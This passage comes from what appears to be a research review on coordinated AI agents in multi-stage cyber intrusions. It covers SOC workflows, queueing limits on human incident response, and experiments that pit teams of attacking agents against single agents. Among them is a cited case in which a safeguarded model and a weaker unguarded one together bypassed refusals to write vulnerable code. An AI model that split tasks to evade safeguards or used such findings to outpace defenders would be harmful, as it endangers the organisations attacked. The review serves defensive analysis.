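# Coordinated AI agents in multi-stage cyber intrusions and the limits of human incident response

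## How network intrusions unfold and how security teams respond

In a network intrusion, someone gets into an organisation's computers without permission and works through them towards a goal, such as copying confidential data or halting production. Damaging intrusions are usually multi-stage, meaning that the attacker must link several steps across several machines, and security staff may notice and interrupt any of them. People used to do nearly all the work of both attack and defence. AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps, now do a growing share of it. Several agents working together might therefore complete an intrusion before human responders can stop it, or attack more organisations at once than those responders can help.

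### The stages of an intrusion

Specialists divide intrusions into different numbers of stages, but four broad ones are enough to follow the evidence. During reconnaissance, the attacker finds out what computers, services and accounts the organisation has. The second stage is first access, when the attacker gets a working entry point into the network, called a foothold. The attacker then spreads to other machines in the network and acquires wider permissions. In the last stage, the attacker carries out the objective, such as stealing files, locking systems for ransom or shutting down equipment.

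In a real intrusion, the attacker has to repeat reconnaissance after reaching each new machine, and every stage breaks down into smaller steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes a simulated corporate attack with 32 such steps in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

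Even a small chance of failure at each step can make a long intrusion hard to complete. An attacker who succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and who gets only one try at each, completes 32 steps in about 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, the figure is about 72%. This estimate is crude because real steps depend on one another and real attackers retry failed steps, but it suggests why skill at isolated exercises may not carry over to whole intrusions, and why a small gain in reliability can make an attacker much more likely to finish.

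In studies of AI-driven intrusions, "end to end" can mean from the entry point to the objective, leaving out some or all of the work of gaining initial access. AISI limits its conclusion about the model it tested to networks where the attacker already has access. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives its attacking agent an entry point and a set of objectives.

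### From log entry to incident

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for intruders. According to *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its role is to limit the damage from attacks that get past an organisation's preventive controls. Some organisations staff their own SOC, and others pay a contractor to run one.

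The centre works from logs, the records that machines and programs keep of their own activity. *Build an SOC*, guidance from NCSC-NL, the Dutch counterpart of Britain's NCSC, lists servers, firewalls, web applications, antivirus software and industrial control systems as sources. Central software gathers the logs, looks for connections between them, checks them against rules and issues alerts, which analysts then sort. NCSC notes that the centre's staff are often a separate team from the people who run the systems they monitor.

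An alert does not by itself establish that an incident has occurred. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guidance on incident response. Its current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, even a single login attempt. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law or security policy.

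Suppose someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account at a manufacturing firm at three in the morning and opens files never before opened from that account. The sign-in is an event, and because the hour is unusual, a monitoring rule produces an alert. The clerk may be finishing month-end work from a hotel abroad, so an analyst has to check what else was done from the account and perhaps phone the clerk. If the facts meet criteria the firm has set in advance, someone declares an incident, which starts the formal response.

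Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use software to filter potentially harmful events down to a number that people can read. They also warn that signs of an incident may become more obvious later in an attack, when the damage may be much larger. Waiting for certainty can therefore give an attacker time to compromise more machines.

### The steps of incident response

Incident response is the work of investigating an intrusion, stopping it, removing the intruder and restoring the systems. It starts with triage, in which responders check whether each reported incident is real, then estimate its severity and urgency to decide which to handle first. Nelson and colleagues say that teams should not handle incidents in order of arrival, because they lack the resources to do so. Priority should depend on factors such as how critical the affected system is, how far the attacker seems to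 have got and how easily the organisation could recover.

Investigators establish what happened, in what order, on which machines and why it was possible. The hardest part is often determining how far the intrusion spread. In the payroll case, the compromise of the clerk's account may be the whole incident, or it may be the only part of a larger intrusion that triggered a rule. Responders therefore have to search machines that have shown no sign of trouble. Nelson and colleagues warn that if responders don't search thoroughly enough, the incident can continue indefinitely on other targets without the organisation's knowledge.

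Containment means cutting the intruder off, for example by isolating machines or disabling accounts. It limits both the damage and the number of machines responders have to investigate. Removal, which the NIST guidance calls eradication, gets rid of malicious programs, breached accounts, the flaws that let the intruder in, and anything else the intruder left behind or could use to return. Recovery then brings systems back to normal operation. Staff check that backups are clean, restore data from them, rebuild machines, change passwords and confirm that everything works. If the intrusion was highly sophisticated and its full scope is unknown, they may even have to replace the hardware.

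The steps of a response don't always happen in strict order. Responders may isolate a machine long before they understand the intrusion, and recovery can start in one part of the network while investigation continues in another. Responders also have to decide how quickly to act. Acting quickly gets the business running again, while watching the intruder for longer may reveal more of what the intruder controls but risks giving them time to gain further access.

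When NIST issued the previous edition of its guidance in 2012, teams usually finished response and recovery within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months. The time to containment determines whether responders stop the intruder before it reaches its objective, and the total hours of work determine how soon the same people are free for the next incident. A team can contain an intrusion quickly and still be tied up for a long time afterward. Response capacity, the number of incidents a team can investigate and contain in a given time, therefore depends on both the speed of containment and the total work each incident requires.

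### Where human authority comes in

Software can already take some of these steps without human input. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating containment actions such as quarantining a malicious program or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. They also suggest authorising outside companies, such as internet providers, to contain certain kinds of attack automatically on an organisation's behalf. They recommend that human responders still be able to choose containment measures themselves, in addition to the automatic ones or instead of them.

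Other decisions belong to people with authority over the business. Shutting down or rebuilding a critical service may need approval from the organisation's leadership, and a response policy should state which roles may disconnect or switch off equipment. A contractor's agreement should state whether the contractor may deactivate a client's services on its own judgement. Under the guidance, responders should talk to the legal department before diverting an intruder into a monitored decoy system to gather evidence. Reporting an incident to the police or a regulator depends on criteria in the response plan and on management's approval.

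In the payroll case, software could isolate the clerk's laptop within seconds. But someone accountable would have to decide whether to take the payroll system offline the day before payday, because that would definitely disrupt the firm in order to prevent a disruption that might never happen. Containment can therefore be automatic while an intrusion stays on ordinary office computers, but it is more likely to wait for a manager once the intrusion reaches a system the business cannot do without.

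### An assistant, an agent and a team of agents

Discussions of AI in intrusions often run together three arrangements that differ a good deal in what they demand of the technology.

When AI assists a person, the person remains the attacker. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 system that worked this way in security testing. A human carried out the model's suggested next steps, checked the results and corrected the strategy. Such help can make a novice more capable or an expert faster, but the human still sets the pace of the work.

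A single AI agent acting alone takes over that middle position. It chooses an action, carries it out with its tools, reads the result and chooses again. How much freedom the agent has is a separate question. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for Alias Robotics, a company that develops security agents, complain of exaggerated claims of full autonomy. They consider a system autonomous when people have delegated decisions to it, and connecting a language model is not enough by itself. Many cases fall between human control and full autonomy, including the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security company Irregular, interprets the campaign as one in which people set the objectives and a model ran most of the intrusion.

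A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that divide a task and pass results to one another, often under the direction of one of them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches et al.) compares a lone agent with two kinds of group. In one, a lead agent adds labour by starting others that work in parallel, each with its own context. In the other, the agents share a communication channel, and only this arrangement lets one agent's discovery change what its peers are doing while they work.

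Coordination should matter most inside a single network, where what one agent learns on one machine may help another agent on a different machine. But an attacker can target thirty companies with thirty agents that don't communicate, and the thirty response teams will be just as busy as if the agents were coordinated. Many simultaneous intrusions would therefore be weak evidence that coordination helps attackers.

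Comparisons between one agent and several also depend on how much computing each side uses. Testers usually set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that the model it was testing kept making progress right up to that limit. Five agents that each get a full budget may beat a single agent simply because together they use five times as many tokens.

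### Cyber ranges with and without defenders

Much of the evidence on what agents can do comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing or training attackers and defenders. Ranges are harder than older exercises, in which a model solves one self-contained security puzzle at a time, because the attacker has to find a way from machine to machine and keep track of what it has learned. Testers score each attempt by counting the steps the attacker completes, the planted markers it finds, or the machines it controls.

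In a range without active defenders, an attacker can make mistakes, set off every alarm and start again, because nobody responds. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would trigger alerts, so AISI could not be sure whether a model would succeed against a well-defended system. Designers can make such a range harder without adding active defenders. The range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier corporate range, and its builders did not deliberately plant a route through it.

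An active defender is a person or AI system that watches the network during the exercise and acts against the intruder. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* ran attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders, which isolates the defenders' effect. The defenders both tightened the security of machines during the attack and looked for the intruder and responded. Closing a weakness before the attacker arrives is closer to maintenance than to incident response, but both lower the attacker's score, so readers can't tell from the score alone which one was responsible. An exercise between AI attackers and AI defenders on one network also doesn't measure how many incidents a human team could handle in a week.

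### The claim in three parts

The worry about coordinated agents rests on three separate propositions, one of which is that AI agents can complete a whole intrusion. The best evidence for this would be an attack on a defended network in which agents got from reconnaissance or first access to the objective without a person stepping in to rescue them.

To test whether coordination adds to what one AI agent can do, researchers need to compare a team of agents with a lone agent, using the same model, network and total computing budget. If the team has a larger budget, it may do better only because it uses more computing.

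The remaining proposition is that responders run out of capacity, and the attacker's speed is an unreliable guide to whether they do. A one-hour intrusion that software contains automatically may take very little of a team's time, while a slow, clumsy one that touches forty machines can occupy it for weeks. Testing the proposition requires evidence of how many incidents responders receive, how long each takes and what goes unattended meanwhile. Responders can also run short of capacity for reasons unrelated to teams of agents. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, links the rising demand to software flaws as well as to AI-driven attacks, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the "Black October" of AI-discovered flaws was a real emergency or an overreaction by the security profession.

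## Why response capacity runs out: queues, false alarms and decision time

A security team's ability to keep up depends largely on how it handles its queue of cases. Cases arrive at times the team doesn't choose, each takes a while to resolve, and new ones wait when no analyst is free. Operations researchers, who study how organisations use limited resources, have long analysed such queues in call centres, and some now apply the same mathematics to security analysts. They can use it to show how a modest rise in work can leave a team far behind, even if it was coping comfortably before.

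### A queue with one team

The arrival rate is the average number of new cases per day. The service rate is the average number the team could close per day if it always had a case to work on. Dividing the arrival rate by the service rate gives the utilisation, which is the share of the team's capacity in use.

In the simplest model, the whole team works on one case at a time, in order of arrival. The average time from a case's arrival to its closure is then:

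mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

A hypothetical team can close 10 cases a day. With 8 arrivals a day, utilisation is 80% and the average case takes 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a day. Only a tenth of a day is work, and the rest is waiting. If arrivals rise by less than a fifth, to 9.5 a day, the average quadruples to two days, although nobody is working more slowly. With 12 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies, because the team falls behind by two cases every day and the delay keeps growing.

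Delays build up well before utilisation reaches 100% because cases arrive unevenly and vary in length. On a quiet day the team runs out of work, and it can't save the idle hours for the next busy day. A team with little slack clears a backlog slowly, and the next busy spell often starts before it has finished.

### How real teams depart from the model

The formula holds only if cases arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. Their lengths must also follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and very long ones are rare. Finally, the team must take cases in order and finish every one.

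Security work meets none of these conditions. One intrusion can set off alerts on several machines, so arrivals come in clusters. Case lengths also vary widely. *Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management* (Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia, 2024) reports that a first look at an alert typically takes a few minutes, while the follow-up on a significant one can take from several hours to days. Such variation lengthens the queue even if the average workload stays the same. If the variance of case lengths were four times what the exponential distribution implies, the average wait at 9.5 arrivals a day would rise from 1.9 days to 4.75.

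Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, found both bursts of arrivals and extremely long cases in the security tickets of a large logistics company. Their data also show how hard it is to infer a team's capacity from its output. The company closed about 33 tickets a day for most of 2019 and about 15 a day after April 2020, while its staff shrank only from about 120 to 103. But the weekly baseline of incidents also halved, from about 200 to about 100, so the team may have closed fewer tickets because fewer arrived rather than because it became less productive.

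Some waiting has little to do with utilisation. In *Monitoring and Improving Managed Security Services inside a Security Operation Center*, Khalili, Zhang and colleagues (2019) logged analysts' work at a centre that served 40 clients. Over 33 day shifts in 2015, alerts waited an average of two hours for an analysis that took less than two minutes. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that analysis occupied only about a fifth of the analysts' time, a level at which the simple model predicts almost no waiting. Each analyst had a fixed set of clients, which can leave one person overloaded while another is idle, but when Khalili and colleagues simulated a shared queue, the wait fell by only about 2%. Perhaps the analysts had other duties, or the logs missed much of their work. Either way, it isn't clear that hiring more analysts would have shortened the wait.

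Real teams also prioritise, which changes which cases wait but doesn't reduce the total work. Suppose 3 of the invented team's 12 daily arrivals are urgent, and analysts drop everything else for them. The urgent cases take 1 ÷ (10 − 3), or about a seventh of a day, just as if the team had no other work, while the backlog of other cases grows without limit. An overloaded team can therefore still respond quickly to its worst incidents if it can recognise them before investigating. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) covers several methods for ordering alerts when analysts are scarce, but researchers tested many of them only in simulations with simplified models of analysts.

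Managers plan for some overload. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) describes a staffing practice in which analysts spend 80% of a shift on alerts, just enough to keep pace, and the rest on reports, training and writing detection rules. In a busy spell, analysts put those other tasks aside, managers help out, and on-call staff come in. If the invented team's 10 cases a day took 80% of its effort, full effort would let it handle 12.5 a day, slightly more than the 12 arrivals that would otherwise overwhelm it. The average case would still take two days, though, and nobody would be writing the rules that might reduce false alarms. In *Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs*, Shah, Ganesan and colleagues propose that organisations with several centres move alerts between them, but this works only while one of the centres has time to spare.

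A team that still can't keep up has to drop cases. If the hypothetical team discarded 4 of its 12 daily cases unexamined, the rest would again take half a day on average. That average would look healthy even if one of the discarded cases was a real intrusion, because it only includes cases the team examined.

The formula also treats the service rate as fixed, but people under pressure may slow down. A practitioner writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers the rule of thumb that above about 70% utilisation, work takes longer and decisions get much worse. If that is roughly right, a team starts losing capacity well before it is fully utilised.

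### Brief surges and lasting increases

Suppose 12 cases a day reach the invented team for five days, after which arrivals return to 8. Ignoring random variation, the team ends the surge 10 cases further behind. It can then clear 2 extra cases a day, so recovery takes another five days. If arrivals return only to 9.5 a day, recovery takes 20 days. The damage from a surge therefore depends heavily on the team's normal spare capacity.

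If a team that can handle 10 cases a day regularly receives 12, it is 60 cases behind after 30 days, and a new case waits six days before anyone opens it. Overtime and postponed training can get a team through a surge, because people can catch up on rest and training afterwards. They work poorly for a lasting increase, which calls for permanent staff, better tools or an explicit decision not to investigate some cases.

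A surge across many organisations is harder to absorb because they may all call on the same outside help. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) assumes, for illustration, that an insurer can assist 5 policyholders a day, or 50 over a ten-day outbreak. In some of the simulated outbreaks, there are more than 50 victims. A company that relies on a contractor for emergencies faces the same risk, since the contractor may already be busy with other clients.

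Automation can speed up arrivals, the team's work or both. If the invented team's arrivals and service rate doubled from 8 and 10 to 16 and 20, it would still have four open cases on average, but each would take half as long. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, found a similar pattern in a model of software flaws awaiting repair. When they made flaws appear four times as fast and sped up attackers and defenders by the same factor, the typical backlog stayed the same, but attackers exploited flaws four times as often. Without the faster defence, the backlog nearly doubled and exploitation rose more than sixfold. The paper's rates are illustrative, and a flaw awaiting repair is not an intrusion in progress. Still, the result suggests that defenders can hold their backlog steady and still suffer more successful attacks.

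### Why most alerts can be false

Much of the work in a security queue has nothing to do with an intruder. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), used a medical test to explain why. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a disease, and the test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

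The same numbers apply to an intrusion detector with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If 1 event in 10,000 is malicious, a million events include 100 malicious ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Analysts therefore receive 10,098 alerts, about 1% of which are for malicious events.

Improving the hit rate barely helps, because even if a detector caught all 100 malicious events, only about 1% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 9%. Axelsson's own example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day, including two intrusions that leave ten records each. Even if the detector missed nothing and raised a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alerts would be false. Nobody had tested how security staff respond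 to false alarms, so he turned to studies of industrial control rooms and concluded that most operators would stop trusting a system whose alarms were false half the time.

If malicious events became ten times as common, the same detector would produce only about 9% more alerts, because nearly all of its alerts had been false alarms. But genuine alerts would rise from 99 to 990. The people who sort alerts would hardly notice the change in volume, while those who investigate and contain confirmed incidents would have ten times as much work. Volume can also rise without an increase in attacks. At the logistics company, incidents rose towards 500 a week in 2025, which Etcibasi and colleagues attribute to new, highly sensitive detection software.

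Real centres filter alerts before analysts see them, so the genuine share of what analysts see may be well above 1%. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) model a large company that receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 208 are genuine. Drawing on their own experience in security operations, they assume that a genuine alert takes between 10 minutes and an hour, depending on severity, which adds up to about 69 hours of work a day. They also assume that software handles all the false alerts. If an analyst spent two minutes on each false alert, the company would need another 26 hours of analyst work a day.

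Having people check more alerts can cause them to dismiss more real attacks. In a simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), increasing analysts' capacity from 12% of alerts to all of them cut the rate of false alarms that led to action roughly twentyfold. It also lowered the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the simulated analysts were only 90% accurate and could now wrongly dismiss any real attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses a similar dilemma, since acting on every alert is costly and ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise, but any wait gives a real intruder more time.

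### Work that people can share and decisions they can't

More analysts can shorten an investigation if they can divide the work, for example by searching different machines at once. *An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2020) models a centre that hires analysts on demand and can split one batch of alerts among several of them. Software can also help existing staff handle more alerts. Ghadermazi and colleagues designed a system that removes some harmless alerts, groups similar ones and sends them to analysts with the right skills. In experiments with a real centre's data, it cut the backlog for an eight-hour shift by 60%.

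Casoria and colleagues distinguish between passing a case to someone with the necessary skills and passing it up to someone more senior. Hiring can fix a shortage of skills, but more analysts can't approve the shutdown of a payroll system if only the finance director has that authority.

Suppose a case needs 12 hours of investigation, which analysts can divide evenly, and then waits 4 hours for a manager's decision. The case takes 16 hours with one analyst, 7 with four and 5 with twelve. Adding more analysts, or software that only speeds up the investigation, can't bring the total below 4 hours. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program can run on extra processors. Similarly, Khalili and colleagues calculated that fully automating one routine check of clients' equipment would cut average analysis time by only about 7%, because the check was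 a small part of the work.

Cases can also queue for a decision. Suppose half of the invented team's cases need a decision from a manager who can settle 6 a day. When 8 cases a day arrive, the manager receives 4, and each decision takes half a day on average, including the wait. If arrivals rise to 11 a day while new software doubles the team's capacity to 20, the analysts' part of a case takes only a ninth of a day on average, but the manager receives 5.5 cases a day and each decision takes an average of two days.

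Organisations can often remove this bottleneck without hiring anyone by authorising in advance a duty officer or software to isolate machines. But if 99% of alerts are false, as in the base-rate calculation, software that isolates a machine after every alert will cut off about a hundred harmless machines for each compromised one. Automatic containment therefore needs better evidence than a raw alert, and trials of automated triage and containment need to count the harmless machines isolated as well as the minutes saved.

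### What arrival rate to put in

Estimating delays with queueing theory requires knowing how many cases arrive and how much work each one takes, and both are uncertain. Casoria and colleagues found no standard benchmark for daily alert volume, and published figures range from a few hundred to well over ten thousand. The work per case is just as uncertain because industry statistics mostly record elapsed time rather than staff time. At the logistics company, a ticket could stay open for up to two weeks so the user could confirm the fix, but this wait took almost no staff time. *SherAgent* (2026) gives figures closer to the inputs required for queueing models, with 10 to 20 minutes of human work for each high-severity alert and hundreds of high-priority alerts a day, but workloads vary too much for these figures to represent every team.

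Small errors in estimating arrivals matter most when a team is near capacity. If the hypothetical team estimates 9 arrivals a day and the true figure is 9.5, it will expect cases to take one day when they actually take two. Undetected intrusions don't enter the queue, however much damage they do.

Coordination between AI agents would affect the calculation only by changing its inputs, for example by producing more intrusions or making each one harder to investigate and contain. Only experiments and incident records can show whether coordination has such effects.

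## Experiments comparing teams of agents with single agents

Researchers have begun to test whether a team of AI agents achieves more than a single agent with the same total computing power. Most of these tests have been outside cybersecurity, and the results depend heavily on the task.

Suppose one agent breaks into a certain system in 20% of its attempts. If five copies try separately without communicating, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. One agent that tries five times in a row has the same chance, though it may take five times as long. A coordinated team of five therefore has to succeed more than 67% of the time, rather than 20%, to show that coordination helps. The real threshold is probably lower, because when one copy of a model fails to break into a system, the next will often fail too.

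### Arguments for and against teams

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make the general case that a group of agents can be more dangerous than its members individually. Software is easy to copy, so anyone who can run one agent can often run many. The agents can divide a task and combine their results, which undermines the assumption that agents with limited abilities are safe. Human hacking teams also divide their work, but they can coordinate only at human speed.

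Agents with different abilities may also make up for one another's limits. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and others that combined a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that had few. When asked for code with security holes, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the two together succeeded 43% of the time. Extra computing power would probably not have closed that gap, since the capable model refused the task and the weaker one lacked the ability to do it.

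Another argument for teams is that a model can take in only so much text at once, and on a long task a single agent accumulates a record of every action and result. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) argued in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that this makes long-term planning fail, and that a single agent that has started on one kind of weakness struggles to go back and try another. Agents with specialised roles can each keep a shorter record.

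The main argument against teams is that agents lose information when they communicate. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) bases this argument on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be the right answer, Y everything an agent has seen, and Z a message the agent writes using only Y. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent with the full record has at least as much information about the answer as an agent that reads only a summary, because summarizing the record can't add information about the answer. But the theorem covers only what information is available, and a model that overlooks things in a long record may still do better with a good summary.

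Agents can also pass on mistakes. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles and answer factual questions about the originals after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for current agents because the model was old and the instructions asked for changes of style, such as a humorous tone. Members of a team can also check one another's work, which a one-way chain of rewrites doesn't allow.

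### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested these arguments on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers at the end. In the others, they reported to a lead agent, talked to one another, or did both. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

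| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line work, including security tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

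On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could study a company's regulatory filings while others looked at news and operations, and a lead agent then combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, the steps had to be done in order. A single agent could finish a task in three steps, while a team divided it into jobs such as checking an inventory that every member could already see.

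An intrusion includes work that can easily be split among agents, such as examining fifty machines for weaknesses, and work in which each step depends on the last, such as getting from a foothold to one particular server. If Kim and colleagues' results carry over, a team should help most with broad searches and least with the steps that follow. The command-line tasks were their closest test to an intrusion, and teams gained almost nothing on them. But each combination of model and arrangement attempted only 20 of those tasks, and the margin of error was typically about 20 percentage points either way.

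The budgets were also tiny, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, compared with the 100 million that AISI allowed. On such a small budget, a few messages between agents use up a noticeable share of the tokens, and a lone agent is unlikely to lose track of its own record. Over 100 million tokens, messages would probably take up a smaller share, and a lone agent would probably have to discard or summarise much of what it had seen. Kim and colleagues may therefore have underestimated what teams can contribute to a long intrusion.

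Two of the experiments' best-known figures are that agents working separately "amplify" errors 17.2 times and agents under a lead agent 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Checking by a lead agent did reduce some mistakes. Logical contradictions affected 12% to 19% of single agents' work, but 9% of the work of teams with a lead agent.

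Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 further comparisons, but the statistical evidence for it is considerably weaker when the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks. The office tasks are also an exception, because the best team did slightly better than single agents even though single agents succeeded on 63% of them. It seems reasonable to expect smaller gains from teams as single agents improve, but not to rely on 45% as the turning point.

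*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* reports that single agents consistently matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. The comparison covered three model families and used equal reasoning budgets. Such questions are simpler than intrusions, though, because the agent doesn't have to explore a network to find the facts.

### Early results on hacking tasks

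Zhu and colleagues' experiment did much to popularise the idea that teams of agents are better at hacking than single agents. They tested GPT-4 agents on 14 real flaws in web software, reproduced in an isolated environment, without telling the agents what the flaws were. The team succeeded in 18% of individual attempts and exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts. Zhu and colleagues report that these rates were 4.3 and 2.0 times those of a single GPT-4 agent, which implies about 4% and 21% for the single agent.

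Five attempts by the single agent did slightly better than one attempt by the team. Zhu and colleagues gave the team and the single agent the same number of attempts, but a team can use far more tokens per attempt. If one team attempt used as much computing as five single-agent attempts, the team had no advantage.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their team with a weak baseline. The single agent came from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) and was already known to do badly without descriptions of the flaws. On a different set of 15 flaws, it had exploited 87% when given a description of each and 7% without the descriptions.

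The team's results depended on both its organisation and the documents its agents could read. When the specialised agents ran at random instead of under direction, the success rate per attempt fell thirteenfold, to below that of the single agent. Removing the specialists' reference documents roughly halved the team's success rate.

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on whole networks rather than single flaws. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and counted a network as a success if the attacker obtained at least one important file or machine in five attempts. Their system succeeded in 37 networks, but obtained all the important files and machines in only 9. The best earlier system they had found, using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in 3. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

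The experiment by Singer and colleagues shows convincingly that reliable tools help a model attack a network, but it provides little evidence about whether AI agents help one another. A language model planned the attack, but ordinary programs did most of the work of the helpers that the paper calls "agents". Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, likened the system to a translator that turns a model's plans into computer commands. When the researchers had language models do all the helpers' work in three networks, the system failed in every one. When a model replaced only one helper, the system could succeed in all three, depending on which helper it was. The researchers limited each model-run helper to ten exchanges per task, which may have contributed to the failures.

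### A live network and a test of fifteen systems

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a live network of about 8,000 machines at a large university. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The agents and ten human professionals earned points for the difficulty and severity of the weaknesses they found.

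With GPT-5 as the model, Lin and colleagues' team of agents scored 53.2, while two single agents scored 38.6 and 19.4. The team had six valid findings and the single agents had four each. Running time may explain part of the gap, since the comparison covered the team's first ten hours of work and the better single agent stopped in under 20 minutes. Chance may also have contributed, because each system had only one scored run.

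The team's advantage may have come from its ability to work for ten hours, which the single agents couldn't do. That ability is valuable in itself, but it doesn't obviously require several agents. On a standard set of short security puzzles, where working for long periods matters less, the team solved 48.6% and a single agent with the same model solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute that difference to chance.

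Two other multi-agent systems found nothing on the university network. One refused the task, and the other, Singer and colleagues' system, stalled during early reconnaissance despite its 37 successes in simulated networks. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid way of organising tasks, so a division of labour that suits one set of networks may fail on another.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline of two general-purpose coding agents with simple instructions. It compared them with 13 systems built for penetration testing, all running on the same DeepSeek model. Each system tried 22 web security challenges twice, for a maximum of 130 points. The best team scored 88, while the coding agents scored 72 and 69 and beat nine of the 13 specialised systems.

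Systems described as multi-agent did not always work as teams. Two of the 13 systems included extra agents that never ran during the tests. Even the highest-scoring team behaved mostly like several single agents trying different ideas at the same time until one succeeded. It averaged 141 seconds for each easy challenge it solved, compared with 321 for the better coding agent. On medium challenges, the averages were 612 and 1,042 seconds. The time saved matters to a defender trying to contain an intruder, but it comes from working in parallel and requires little communication between agents.

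The second-place team, with 83 points, is more likely to have benefited from coordination because its members kept a shared record of what they had learned. It scored 15 points on the hard challenges, more than any other system. But each hard success was worth five points, so it had only one more than the best team overall and two more than each coding agent. It was also slow, averaging about 54 minutes per easy or medium success. A team with three planning agents scored just 48, partly because the planners gave conflicting advice.

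Peng and colleagues reported token use but did not hold it equal between single agents and teams. They found that single agents did not necessarily use fewer tokens than teams that solved a similar number of challenges. A single agent rereads its growing record at every turn, so in their illustration two early turns use about 21,000 tokens and two later ones about 81,000. Team members can each work from a shorter record, which may offset the extra tokens used by running more agents. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams achieved less per token, but on much shorter tasks.

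Web challenges are also far shorter than a multi-stage intrusion. When a challenge required attackers to link several flaws, only about 17% of attempts succeeded. Eight of the 13 specialised systems reported a false answer at least once. Such false reports would be a particular problem for a team that stops all its members when one announces success.

### Whether better models make teams unnecessary

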